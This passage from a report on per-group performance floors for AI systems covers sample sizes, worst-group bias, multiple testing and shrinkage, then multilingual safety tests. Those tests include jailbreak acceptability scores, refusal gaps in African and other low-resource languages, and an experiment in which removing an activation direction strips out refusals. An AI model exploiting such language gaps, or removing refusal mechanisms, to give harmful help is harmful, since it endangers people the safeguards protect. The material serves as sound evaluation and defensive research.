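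The clause should require a new test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model, since an update that helps most callers can make recognition worse for one accent. It also has to specify what happens if the service fails the test for a group. Until the supplier passes a new test, the buyer could either refuse to accept the service for that group or withhold payment for that group's calls, and could also charge the supplier for human captioners.

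## Choosing the groups and the number of tests

A performance floor protects only the groups it lists, so the choice of groups matters as much as the choice of threshold. For example, a contract that limits word errors for each listed accent does not protect speakers of other accents. An overly broad group, such as "other languages", can have an acceptable average even when the system serves some of its members badly. But if the groups are too narrow, testers won't have enough data to show that each one meets the floor.

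### Combinations of categories

Testing for race and sex separately, which the US hiring guidelines accept, can miss a failure that affects only one combination, such as Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) found in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that standard machine learning methods can produce such hidden gaps on real data.

Testing every combination of characteristics is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain very few people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only six are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four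 racial or ethnic categories produces 32 combinations, eight of which have fewer than ten patients. Testers often drop such small groups or merge them into "other".

Kearns and colleagues keep the problem manageable by multiplying each group's disparity by its share of the population. A 50-point disparity for 1% of the population then counts the same as a one-point disparity for half the population. This weighting makes sense for a rule about total unfairness, but it would defeat the purpose of a performance floor, which is to protect every group, however small.

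Testers should also define the groups before they see the results. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to a group defined as exactly the people it gets wrong. First language, age and place of upbringing are better starting points because testers can record them in advance.

### Dialects, scripts and mixed speech

A label such as "English" or "Hindi" covers very different ways of speaking and writing. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard American English and reworded them in other dialects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o-mini got 95.2% of the reworded questions right in Chicano English and 92.4% in Southern English. This somewhat overstates the gap with Standard American English because it leaves out questions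 that the model gets wrong in Standard American English but right in a dialect. A single score for English would still hide any real difference between dialects.

Users of the same language can also differ in the script they write. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health charity. People wrote 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu messages in the Latin alphabet, so a test set written only in native script would leave out most of what these users send.

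The researchers asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The stronger models' F-scores were on average 1 to 8 points lower for romanized messages, and the gap in Nepali reached 24 points. The models are no longer current, but the results also show that the choice of measure can affect which groups fall below a floor. On average, four models recognised nearly the same share of emergencies in native script (66.8%) and romanized text (65.4%), but their recognition of non-emergencies fell from 83.4% to 67.4%. These averages would miss an 80% floor for emergencies in both scripts, but would miss the same floor for non-emergencies only in romanized text.

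A good score in one script is weak evidence that a model will do well in another. *Script Sensitivity* (2026) reports that only two of the five best models on native-script Sinhala were also among the five best on romanized Sinhala.

People who switch languages within a sentence may not belong to any group on the list. A test with separate sets of Yoruba and English recordings does not cover someone who mixes the two. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) tested five speech recognition systems on mixed speech from YouTube videos and podcasts. Although every system was given the main language, the best one had an average word error rate of 35.9% across 12 languages, with a high of about 46% in Yoruba. These rates are far above published figures for speech in a single language, but those figures come from different recordings, so part of the difference may be due to the informal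 conversations in *AfriSwitch*.

*CoSE-E* (2026) isolates the effect better by comparing mixed and single-language versions of utterances. Mixing languages significantly raised the word error rate in 39 of 62 comparisons. The researchers reported the speech recognition program Whisper separately because it failed differently, by picking one language and translating the rest into English.

### Users whose group is unknown

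An overall score reveals little about a small group, but developers often don't know which group a user belongs to. Some guess from names, locations or ways of writing, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) warns that this often introduces bias and raises legal concerns. Wrong guesses can also hide a failure. Suppose a system scores 80% for speakers of a dialect and 95% for everyone else. If one in five people the developer labels as dialect speakers isn't one, the measured score for the dialect will be 83%, enough to pass a floor of 82%.

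The law may restrict collecting better labels, especially for ethnicity or health. Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 give developers a wider legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the conditions. The use must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate. The developer must also secure the data, limit their reuse and delete them after correcting the bias. A developer who deletes the labels will need new ones to test the next version.

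Testers can avoid recording every user's background by recruiting volunteers who agree to state their dialect, age or ethnicity. They can then score each group directly, provided the volunteers speak and write as real users do.

### How many tests one group needs

The simplest calculation applies when a system makes no mistakes at all. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 299 harmful requests in a random sample in one language. If its true harmful compliance rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

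$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

or just under 5%. Testers can therefore rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. With 298 requests, they would just miss that standard. In general, no failures in $n$ tests rule out a failure rate above about $3/n$.

If one request fails, testers need 473 requests in total to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Requiring zero failures in 299 requests would also reject many good systems. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

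For a floor on accuracy, testers have to allow for some mistakes. Suppose the floor is 95% and a group passes only if its lower confidence bound is above that level. If $t$ is the floor and $a$ is the group's true score, the number of independent tests needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{t(1-t)} + z\sqrt{a(1-a)}}{a-t}\right)^2$$

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and $z$ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of passing. The required number of tests is about 830 if the true score is 97%, and about 3,700 if it is 96%, because the difference between the score and the floor is then half as large. These figures assume correct grading, and running more tests does not remove an LLM judge's mistakes.

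Tests on this scale are expensive when there are many groups. According to *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), an earlier benchmark called DialectBench covers 281 language varieties. Running 830 tests for each variety would require more than 230,000 answers.

Very small groups can't pass, even with a perfect score. A 95% floor requires at least 59 tests, because a system that was right exactly 95% of the time would get 58 out of 58 right slightly more than 5% of the time. Showing that a system fails can take very few tests. A system that was right 95% of the time would get three out of ten wrong only about 1% of the time.

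Real audits often have too little data. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risks, the median subgroup had 308 patients and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Reliably detecting a five-point gap between two groups would have taken at least 8,000 patients in each. In another clinical study, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough data for the intended comparison. Testing one group against a floor usually takes less data than comparing two groups, because a fixed threshold, unlike another group's score, has no sampling error.

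Standard formulas are also unreliable in small samples. If a system gets all 30 of a group's questions right, the textbook confidence interval has zero width, at exactly 100%. An exact calculation gives a lower bound of 90.5%. Testers should use exact bounds or Wilson intervals, which handle small samples better than the textbook formula does.

A report on a performance floor should allow three results for each group: pass, fail and not enough data. Counting "not enough data" as a pass would give developers a reason to test small groups as little as possible. It shouldn't count as a proven failure either, but a regulator could withhold approval for that group until more results arrive.

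### Why the lowest measured score is too low

Measuring every group and checking whether the lowest score reaches the floor can mislead, because the lowest-scoring group has usually had bad luck in the test as well as, perhaps, bad service. Suppose 20 groups all have a true score of 95% and testers ask 200 independent questions in each. The expected lowest score is about 92%, or about 91% with 100 groups.

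More tests reduce this bias. With 1,000 questions per group, the expected lowest score among the 20 groups rises to about 93.7%. In smaller tests, the problem remains even with a comfortable margin. If all 20 groups had a true score of 97% and the test used 200 questions per group, at least one group would measure below 95% more than half of the time.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports the same effect in practice. The study set a separate threshold for each of four groups so that a classifier's list of possible answers would contain the right one 90% of the time. The worst group's measured rate averaged 85.6% to 88.4%. The paper attributes most of this shortfall to reporting the lowest of the four measured rates, based on a simulation of a method that truly reached 90% in every group.

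The group that scores worst can also change from sample to sample. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how well a model detected toxic comments about eight identity groups, with about 400 comments for each. When they repeatedly redrew the sample, the group with the lowest score in the original test came last in fewer than half of the new samples. On another test, they divided the same examples at random into ten groups. The number of prompts that significantly improved the result fell from 17 of 22 to none, although the model's answers were the same.

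The lowest score can also understate progress. In a test across six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the worst-served language, by 6.1 points. The lowest score rose by only 2.4 points because German became the lowest-scoring language. A report that gives every group's score before and after a change would show the full improvement for Amharic speakers.

Marchenko and Somov also tried smoother measures, such as the average of the worst quarter of groups. These gave more repeatable results, but mainly because they ranked prompts in almost the same order as the overall average. Such measures are therefore poor replacements for a floor.

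Testers can put a reliable lower limit on the true worst-group score by calculating a 95% lower confidence bound for each group and taking the lowest one. The worst group's own bound is at or below its true score 95% of the time, and the lowest bound can't be higher than that group's bound. This limit can be well below the true score. In the example with 200 questions and a lowest measured score of 92%, the lower bound for the group with that score would be about 88%, although every group's true score was 95%.

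To get a single best estimate of the worst group's score, testers can use half of the data to pick the group that appears worst and the other half to score it. The second score excludes the bad luck that led to the group's selection. It may still overestimate the worst group's score, because the testers may have picked the wrong group.

### Requiring every group to pass

Testing each group separately at 95% confidence protects users without correcting for the number of groups. If a system is bad, at least one group's true performance is below the floor. That group has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the system passes only if every group does. Adding more groups can only make a wrong pass less likely.

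Good systems often fail when every group must pass. If a system's true score is 97% for each of 20 groups, then with 830 tests per group it has about a 90% chance of passing for any one group. If the groups' results are independent, its chance of passing for all 20 is only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Raising that to 90% requires a 99.5% chance for each group, which takes about 1,580 tests per group.

| True score in every group | Tests for a 90% chance that one group passes | Tests per group for a 90% chance that all 20 pass |
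|---|---|---|
| 96% | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| 97% | 830 | 1,580 |
| 98% | 320 | 570 |

These numbers come from the formula above, and exact calculations give somewhat larger ones. A developer can also reduce the number of tests needed by improving the system. Raising the true score from 97% to 98% cuts the total for 20 groups from 31,600 tests to 11,400.

Repeated attempts make a wrong pass more likely. A system with a 5% chance of passing wrongly has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Choosing the best of many versions can also produce a higher score by chance. Marchenko and Somov found that the best of 36 prompts raised the lowest score for toxic comments by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points they would expect from chance alone. The tester should limit the number of attempts, or make the developer choose a final version before testing it on new questions.

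### Finding the groups that fail

Correcting for the number of tests matters when testers want to name failing groups, for example to withdraw a service in one language. Suppose 20 groups all perform exactly at the floor, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing such a group. Testers then have a 64% chance of wrongly naming at least one group.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of groups, so each of 20 groups has a 0.25% chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it to compare each patient group with everyone else. The correction misses more real failures as the number of groups grows. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines several tests with the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups. A regulator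 who plans to withdraw a service might want the stricter correction, while a developer looking for problems could accept more false alarms.

Testers may also search the data for failing groups that nobody listed. Ordinary confidence bounds are then too optimistic because testers use the same data to find the group and to test it. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) reports simulations in which ordinary bounds for a subgroup found this way held only 87% to 92% of the time, while corrected bounds held close to 95% of the time. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers bounds on disparities that hold for a whole collection of groups at once, so an auditor can inspect all the results before deciding which group to report. Testing a suspected group on new data is simpler, if enough are available.

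*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a search that directs new tests towards groups with poor early results while controlling false alarms. If such a search finds nothing, a badly served group may still exist, particularly if the auditor generates test cases that differ from real users' requests.

### Translated prompts and repeated runs

The calculations above count independent tests, and a large set of results may contain far fewer of these than it has items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, or 2,500 items in total. A model that fails a problem in one language is more likely to fail it in another. For one real model, the standard error (the typical sampling error of its average score) was 0.86 points when Miller treated all 2,500 items as independent,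 but 1.62 points when he accounted for the link between versions of the same problem. About 700 independent items would give the same standard error as the second figure.

If a floor applies to each language separately, MGSM provides only 250 problems for testing each one. Translating them into another language adds a group but no new problems. If the original set leaves out an important kind of request, so does every translation, and all the languages may pass because none was tested on it.

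Using the same problems helps when comparing languages, because differences in the problems' difficulty partly cancel out. It also makes groups more likely to pass or fail together, so the chance that all 20 compliant groups pass would typically be between 12% and 90%. The protection against passing a bad system still holds, because it depends only on the chance that one failing group passes.

Repeated runs of one prompt have a similar limit. If testers run each of $M$ tasks $R$ times, the standard error of the average is

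$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/R}{M}}$$

where $B$ measures how much success rates vary between tasks and $W$ how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), running 20 tasks 20 times each gave a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as independent would have given 2.5 points.

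The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a test that ran 40 tasks ten times each in English and Korean, giving 800 results. Suppose a model made no mistakes in the 400 Korean results. If those results were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above 0.75%. But a model may always fail at some kinds of task and never at others, in which case 40 tasks can rule out only a rate above 7.2%.

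The right calculation depends on whether testers want to measure performance on the exact questions in a test or on the wider range of similar questions, a distinction made in NIST's *New Report* (February 2026). Repeated runs can measure performance on the exact questions very precisely. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed 495 results from repeated runs of coding problems. Treating the results as independent made confidence intervals about twice as wide as they should be for those exact problems, but only half as wide as they should be for new ones. A performance floor is meant to protect users who will ask new questions, so it needs the wider intervals calculated for new questions.

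### Borrowing data from other groups

When a group has little data, a statistical model can borrow information from the others. This is called partial pooling or shrinkage. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues call empirical Bayes, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \hat{\mu} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(Z_g - \hat{\mu})$$

where $Z_g$ is the group's measured score, $\hat{\mu}$ is an average over all groups, $\tau^2$ is the variance of true scores between groups and $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance of the group's score. A group with plenty of data has a small $\sigma_g^2$ and keeps nearly its own score. The model pulls a group with little data most of the way to the average.

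Shrinkage usually makes the estimates more accurate overall. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues compared estimates from samples of 5,000 patients with the true values in a much larger dataset. Shrinkage reduced the average error substantially, especially in groups of 25 patients or fewer. Their own method, structured regression, can also use patients' characteristics and results from related groups. For example, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can use data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were up to 20% narrower than ordinary ones.

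Shrinkage can raise a failing group's estimated score above the performance floor. Suppose the average is 95%, true scores typically vary by two points between groups, and one group gets 84% right on 50 questions. If the sampling variance is the same as for a group that scores 95%, the formula gives the group's own result a weight of about 0.3 and estimates its score at 91.7%. The group would then pass a 90% floor that it fails on its own data. With 1,000 questions and the same measured score, the estimate would be 85.2%.

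The pooled estimate may well be the better guess if the group resembles the others, but the worst-served group may be unusual for the same reason it needs a floor, such as using a script that rarely appears in the training data. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) points out that shrinkage can lower the total error over many tasks while making conclusions about a single task unreliable. Herlihy and colleagues found good coverage, but only as an average over all groups, so it doesn't guarantee that the worst group's interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

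Borrowing from similar groups reduces the problem. A model could pull the score for romanized Telugu towards the scores for other romanized languages instead of towards an average that English dominates. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses a small number of reliable labels to correct a machine learning model's predictions for bias, then uses those predictions as the reference point instead of one common average.

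Pooling is safest when used to decide where to test next. A developer can use a model to screen hundreds of dialects and combinations, then collect enough data to judge each doubtful group on its own results. For the group with a measured score of 84% and a pooled estimate of 91.7%, the developer would ask several hundred more questions before deciding whether it passes.

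## How refusals and jailbreak resistance vary across languages

Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. Researchers first found weaker refusals in these languages in 2023, and several 2026 studies found them again, although the gap is much smaller in two recent commercial models. A model that fails to refuse doesn't always give harmful help, because a model that is very poor at Somali, for example, often replies with nonsense. Anthropic publishes safety results for its current models but pools them across seven languages, so outsiders can't check whether each language meets a floor.

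### The joint test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Singapore's government AI institute led and ran with institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Union. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two open-weight models that newer versions have since overtaken, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The models are labelled only A and B in the published results.

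The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the test, and native speakers checked the translations. A full set had 699 prompts per language: 251 on jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages, such as Cantonese, had only part of the set. An LLM judge graded the answers first, then people graded them, and the human grade counted when the two differed.

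The main measure was acceptability, the share of answers that were both relevant and safe. It is not a refusal rate, because some prompts were harmless and a model should answer them. Subtracting it from 100% does not give the harmful compliance rate, because an answer can also be unacceptable for being irrelevant.

Mean acceptability was 85.1% for model A and 73.7% for model B. Scores were slightly lower in most languages than in English, including in well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, but all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. Model A scored above 80% in every language and model B above 60%. Model A would therefore meet a floor of 80% in every language, but model B would not.

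That floor would miss poor protection against jailbreaks, the weakest of the five categories, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. These prompts make up 36% of a full set, so a model that handled half of them well could still reach 80% overall by handling 97% of the rest well. A safety floor has to apply to each category as well as to each language.

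The choice of model mattered as much as the language. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a single category, more than the overall gap between English and any other language.

On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for model A and about 14% below for model B. The English answers often opened with a warning and then gave information that graders thought could help someone intrude on another person's privacy. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the comparison used only 148 prompts and picked the best of several other languages. But requiring every language to match English would have set a low standard for privacy.

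The institutes also tested whether an LLM judge could replace human graders. The judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. In the worst case, if all the errors were in the same direction, a score of 80% from the judge in Japanese could mean a true score of 61%.

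Disagreement arose most often when an answer began with a warning and then supplied harmful content anyway. The judge often accepted such answers. These errors are more serious than random noise because they hide the failures a performance floor is meant to catch. Outside English, disagreement was most frequent on jailbreaks, where the models were also weakest.

These figures come from a single run in each language, although the institutes repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and found the results consistent enough. Most languages had few graders. The jailbreak test also put the developer's instructions and the user's text in one message. Finished products normally keep them separate, so the scores near 50% may not match what users would see. Sampling error on 251 prompts is only about six points either way, so it can't explain those scores.

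### Refusals in African languages

Several studies of African languages count refusals instead of grading whole answers. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and reports these approximate rates:

| Language | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Yoruba | 55% |
| Igbo | 50% |
| Hausa | 40% |
| Igala | 35% |

The test had only 14 prompts per language, too few to establish which of the four languages was worst. A single answer moves a rate by seven points. If the Igala figure represents 5 refusals out of 14, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%. For Yoruba, with 8 out of 14, it runs from 33% to 79%.

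It is also hard to know how much of the gap with English comes from the language. The English prompts were blunt, while the others placed the request in a cultural setting. The program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I can't" or answers of fewer than 20 words, so it would have recorded a long, polite refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Multilingual tests run a real risk of this error. The institutes' graders noted that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which speakers of those languages may find rude.

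Faruna sums up the loss of refusals in one number, defined as

$$1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

where $R_L$ is the refusal rate in the other language and $R_{EN}$ the rate in English. For Igala this gives 0.61. The published value is 0.55, which is the plain difference between 90% and 35%, and the values for the other three languages are plain differences too. Anyone who wants to compare them with another study should go back to the refusal rates.

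*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) is a better guide to what happens when a model does not refuse. Dahir gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. An LLM judge classified each answer as a refusal, substantive help or unclear (off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language). Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked 74 of the judge's labels and agreed with all of them. Dahir also gave each model 50 harmless requests in Somali.

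| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Harmless Somali requests answered helpfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% |

All four models are much less safe in Somali when judged by refusals, but the difference is less clear when judged by harmful compliance. Aya helped with 17% of the harmful requests in English and only 4% in Somali. If a floor capped the harmful compliance rate at 5%, Aya would fail in English and pass in Somali, even though it gave a useful answer to only one of 50 harmless requests in Somali.

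A limit on over-refusal only partly solves this. It would catch Aya, which refused 34% of the harmless Somali requests, but not Llama, which refused none and was helpful just as rarely. A low harmful compliance rate is a good sign only if the model is also of some use in the language.

The 30 answers that the judge classed as harmful help were also mostly poor. Only nine were coherent passages in Somali, and all nine came from Gemma, the model with the best Somali. This suggests that as small models get better at a language, their incoherent answers may become usable harmful ones unless refusals improve at the same time.

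Other languages show the same pattern as Somali. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compares several groups of models, including four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). These four gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% of the time in four lower-resource languages, so on that measure they were safer in the languages they understood worst. When the researchers asked the same models to summarise each request's harmful goal in English, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but for between 10.0% and 48.4% in the four lower-resource languages.

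The reasons answers were harmless also varied by language. In English, 70.1% of the small models' harmless answers were real refusals. In the six other languages tested, the share ranged from 23.3% to 60.8%, and many of the remaining harmless answers were failures to respond properly. For closed-weight models, which developers offer only as a service, the share ranged from 65.6% to 92.2%, depending on the language.

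### Commercial models and open models

The most recent comparison of commercial and open models comes from Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*. They tested Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with an English version of every prompt. The prompts came in harmful and harmless pairs set in the same local situation, and native speakers checked them. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored 2,500 answers from each model for safety and for the quality of the language, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the results, with the African scores averaged over the ten languages:

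| Model | Safety in English | Safety in African languages | Language quality in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (commercial) | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (commercial) | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 66.9 | 47.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The two commercial models lose 2 and 5 points outside English, while the open models lose between 19 and 44. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B are almost equal in English, so a buyer in Lagos who relied on an English test would miss the 14-point gap between them in African languages.

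These scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave its highest score to GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family. The government institutes chose a judge unrelated to either model they tested. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Size explains part of the difference between models, but not all of it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 101 and even the larger Llama 3.3 70B refused no prompts in Yoruba, though they refused many in English. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, also had a large gap, refusing 46 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another older commercial model, understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and resisted most attacks in all three, so good comprehension need not make a model easier to misuse.

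Someone who runs an open model can add a guardrail model, a separate program that labels each request as safe or unsafe before it reaches the chatbot. Azime and colleagues found that in African languages, nearly half of the guardrail models they tested had an F-score of 53.1% or less, compared with about 50% for random labelling. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to let harmful requests through, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. General-purpose commercial models did the same job much better, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points lower in African languages than in English.

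### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because it doesn't detect the harm, or it might detect the harm internally and still not refuse. The two failures look the same in the model's output, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internals of three small open-weight models.

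They first measured refusals in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The low-resource results differ a great deal between models:

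| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 4.4% | 9.8% | 72.7% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 40.2% | 54.9% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 44.8% | 74.3% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 40.9% | 67.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 38.6% | 86.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 20.8% | 66.6% |
| Ten high-resource languages | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% |

Amharic is the worst-served language for Qwen and Llama, but for Gemma it is Burmese, so testers can't use one difficult language to check every model. Qwen's best result in the table, in Yoruba, is misleading. The model refused 43.5% of harmful requests in that language and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

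An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, counted the refusals. It agreed with human graders on 92.5% of 600 examples. It mislabeled other responses as refusals more often than it missed real refusals, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

To look for signs of harm inside a model, the researchers used its activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference. This gives a direction $v$ that points from harmless to harmful:

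$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

The two $\mu$ terms are the averages, $h(x)$ is the list of activations for a new prompt $x$, and $s(x)$ is that prompt's harmfulness score.

The score still worked in languages that were not used to build it. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This was true even in some cases where the model refused less than a quarter of the harmful prompts.

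But the scores for harmful prompts were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score passes 5. In English, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1. In Khmer, they score about 4 and −1. The score separates the two kinds of prompt equally well in both languages, but in Khmer the model answers both.

The researchers then tested whether the direction affects refusals by changing the activations, which gives better evidence than a correlation. When they removed the direction, refusals of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. When they added it, refusals returned in many low-resource languages, though they had to add more of it than in English.

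The explanation does not cover every failure. The researchers built a program that classified prompts by their activations and added the direction only when a prompt looked harmful. The program had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful prompts that Qwen still answered, but adding the direction did not stop Qwen from answering them. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the program had wrongly classified as harmless.

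A high score also doesn't prove that a model understands a request, since a few familiar words might be enough to raise the score. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* found that small models often couldn't summarise the harmful goal of a request in a lower-resource language, which would fit this explanation.

AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, provides outside evidence of the same kind of failure. It could usually recognise a harmful request when asked to, but often handled one badly. When Azime and colleagues asked it to label requests in those languages as safe or unsafe, it reached an F-score of 90.6%, the best of the open models, but its own answers scored only 55.1 out of 100 for safety.

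### A different result for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (August 2026) reach a partly different conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Mistral, Llama, Qwen 2.5 and AfriqueQwen, all open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers prepared two versions of each harmful prompt, a corrected literal translation and one rewritten to suit local culture.

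Oppong and colleagues also computed the shift in activations from harmless to harmful prompts, but in English alone. They then calculated how much of this English shift, $r_{en}$, reappears in the corresponding shift for another language, $r_\ell$:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}}$$

The share was below 10% for almost every combination of model and language, and negative in several. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. The literal and localised prompts produced very similar shifts, so cultural wording was not the main reason for the loss.

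Some of the disagreement with Aziz and colleagues comes from what each study measures. A small shift can still separate two groups of prompts perfectly if the scores within each group vary little, so a retained share of 8% is compatible with a good harmfulness score. A negative share, such as the −7% for Amharic in Llama, is harder to explain because it means that harmful prompts lie, on average, on the harmless side of the English direction. The studies also used different prompts and model layers, and Aziz and colleagues built their direction from ten languages instead of one, so it may capture a pattern that is less specific to English.

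Neither study settles the matter for larger models. Oppong and colleagues also didn't test the effect of changing the activations, so their evidence is correlational. They warn that models break Amharic words into so many fragments that this may distort the measurements.

They calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal, in English or the language of the prompt, rather than counting actual refusals. The probability averaged about 1% and was highest in Hausa, at nearly 4%. This measure misses refusals worded differently, so it doesn't estimate how often the models refused. Native speakers who read the answers found repetition, sudden changes of language and corrupted Amharic script. They also found a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, a failure that poor command of the language can't explain.

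### What developers publish

Developers can test their own current models on far more prompts than most outside researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, reports tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. The prompts cover 16 policy areas, and the card gives the results for all seven languages together:

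| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests: harmless answers | Harmless requests: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API, without added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| On Claude.ai, with Anthropic's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

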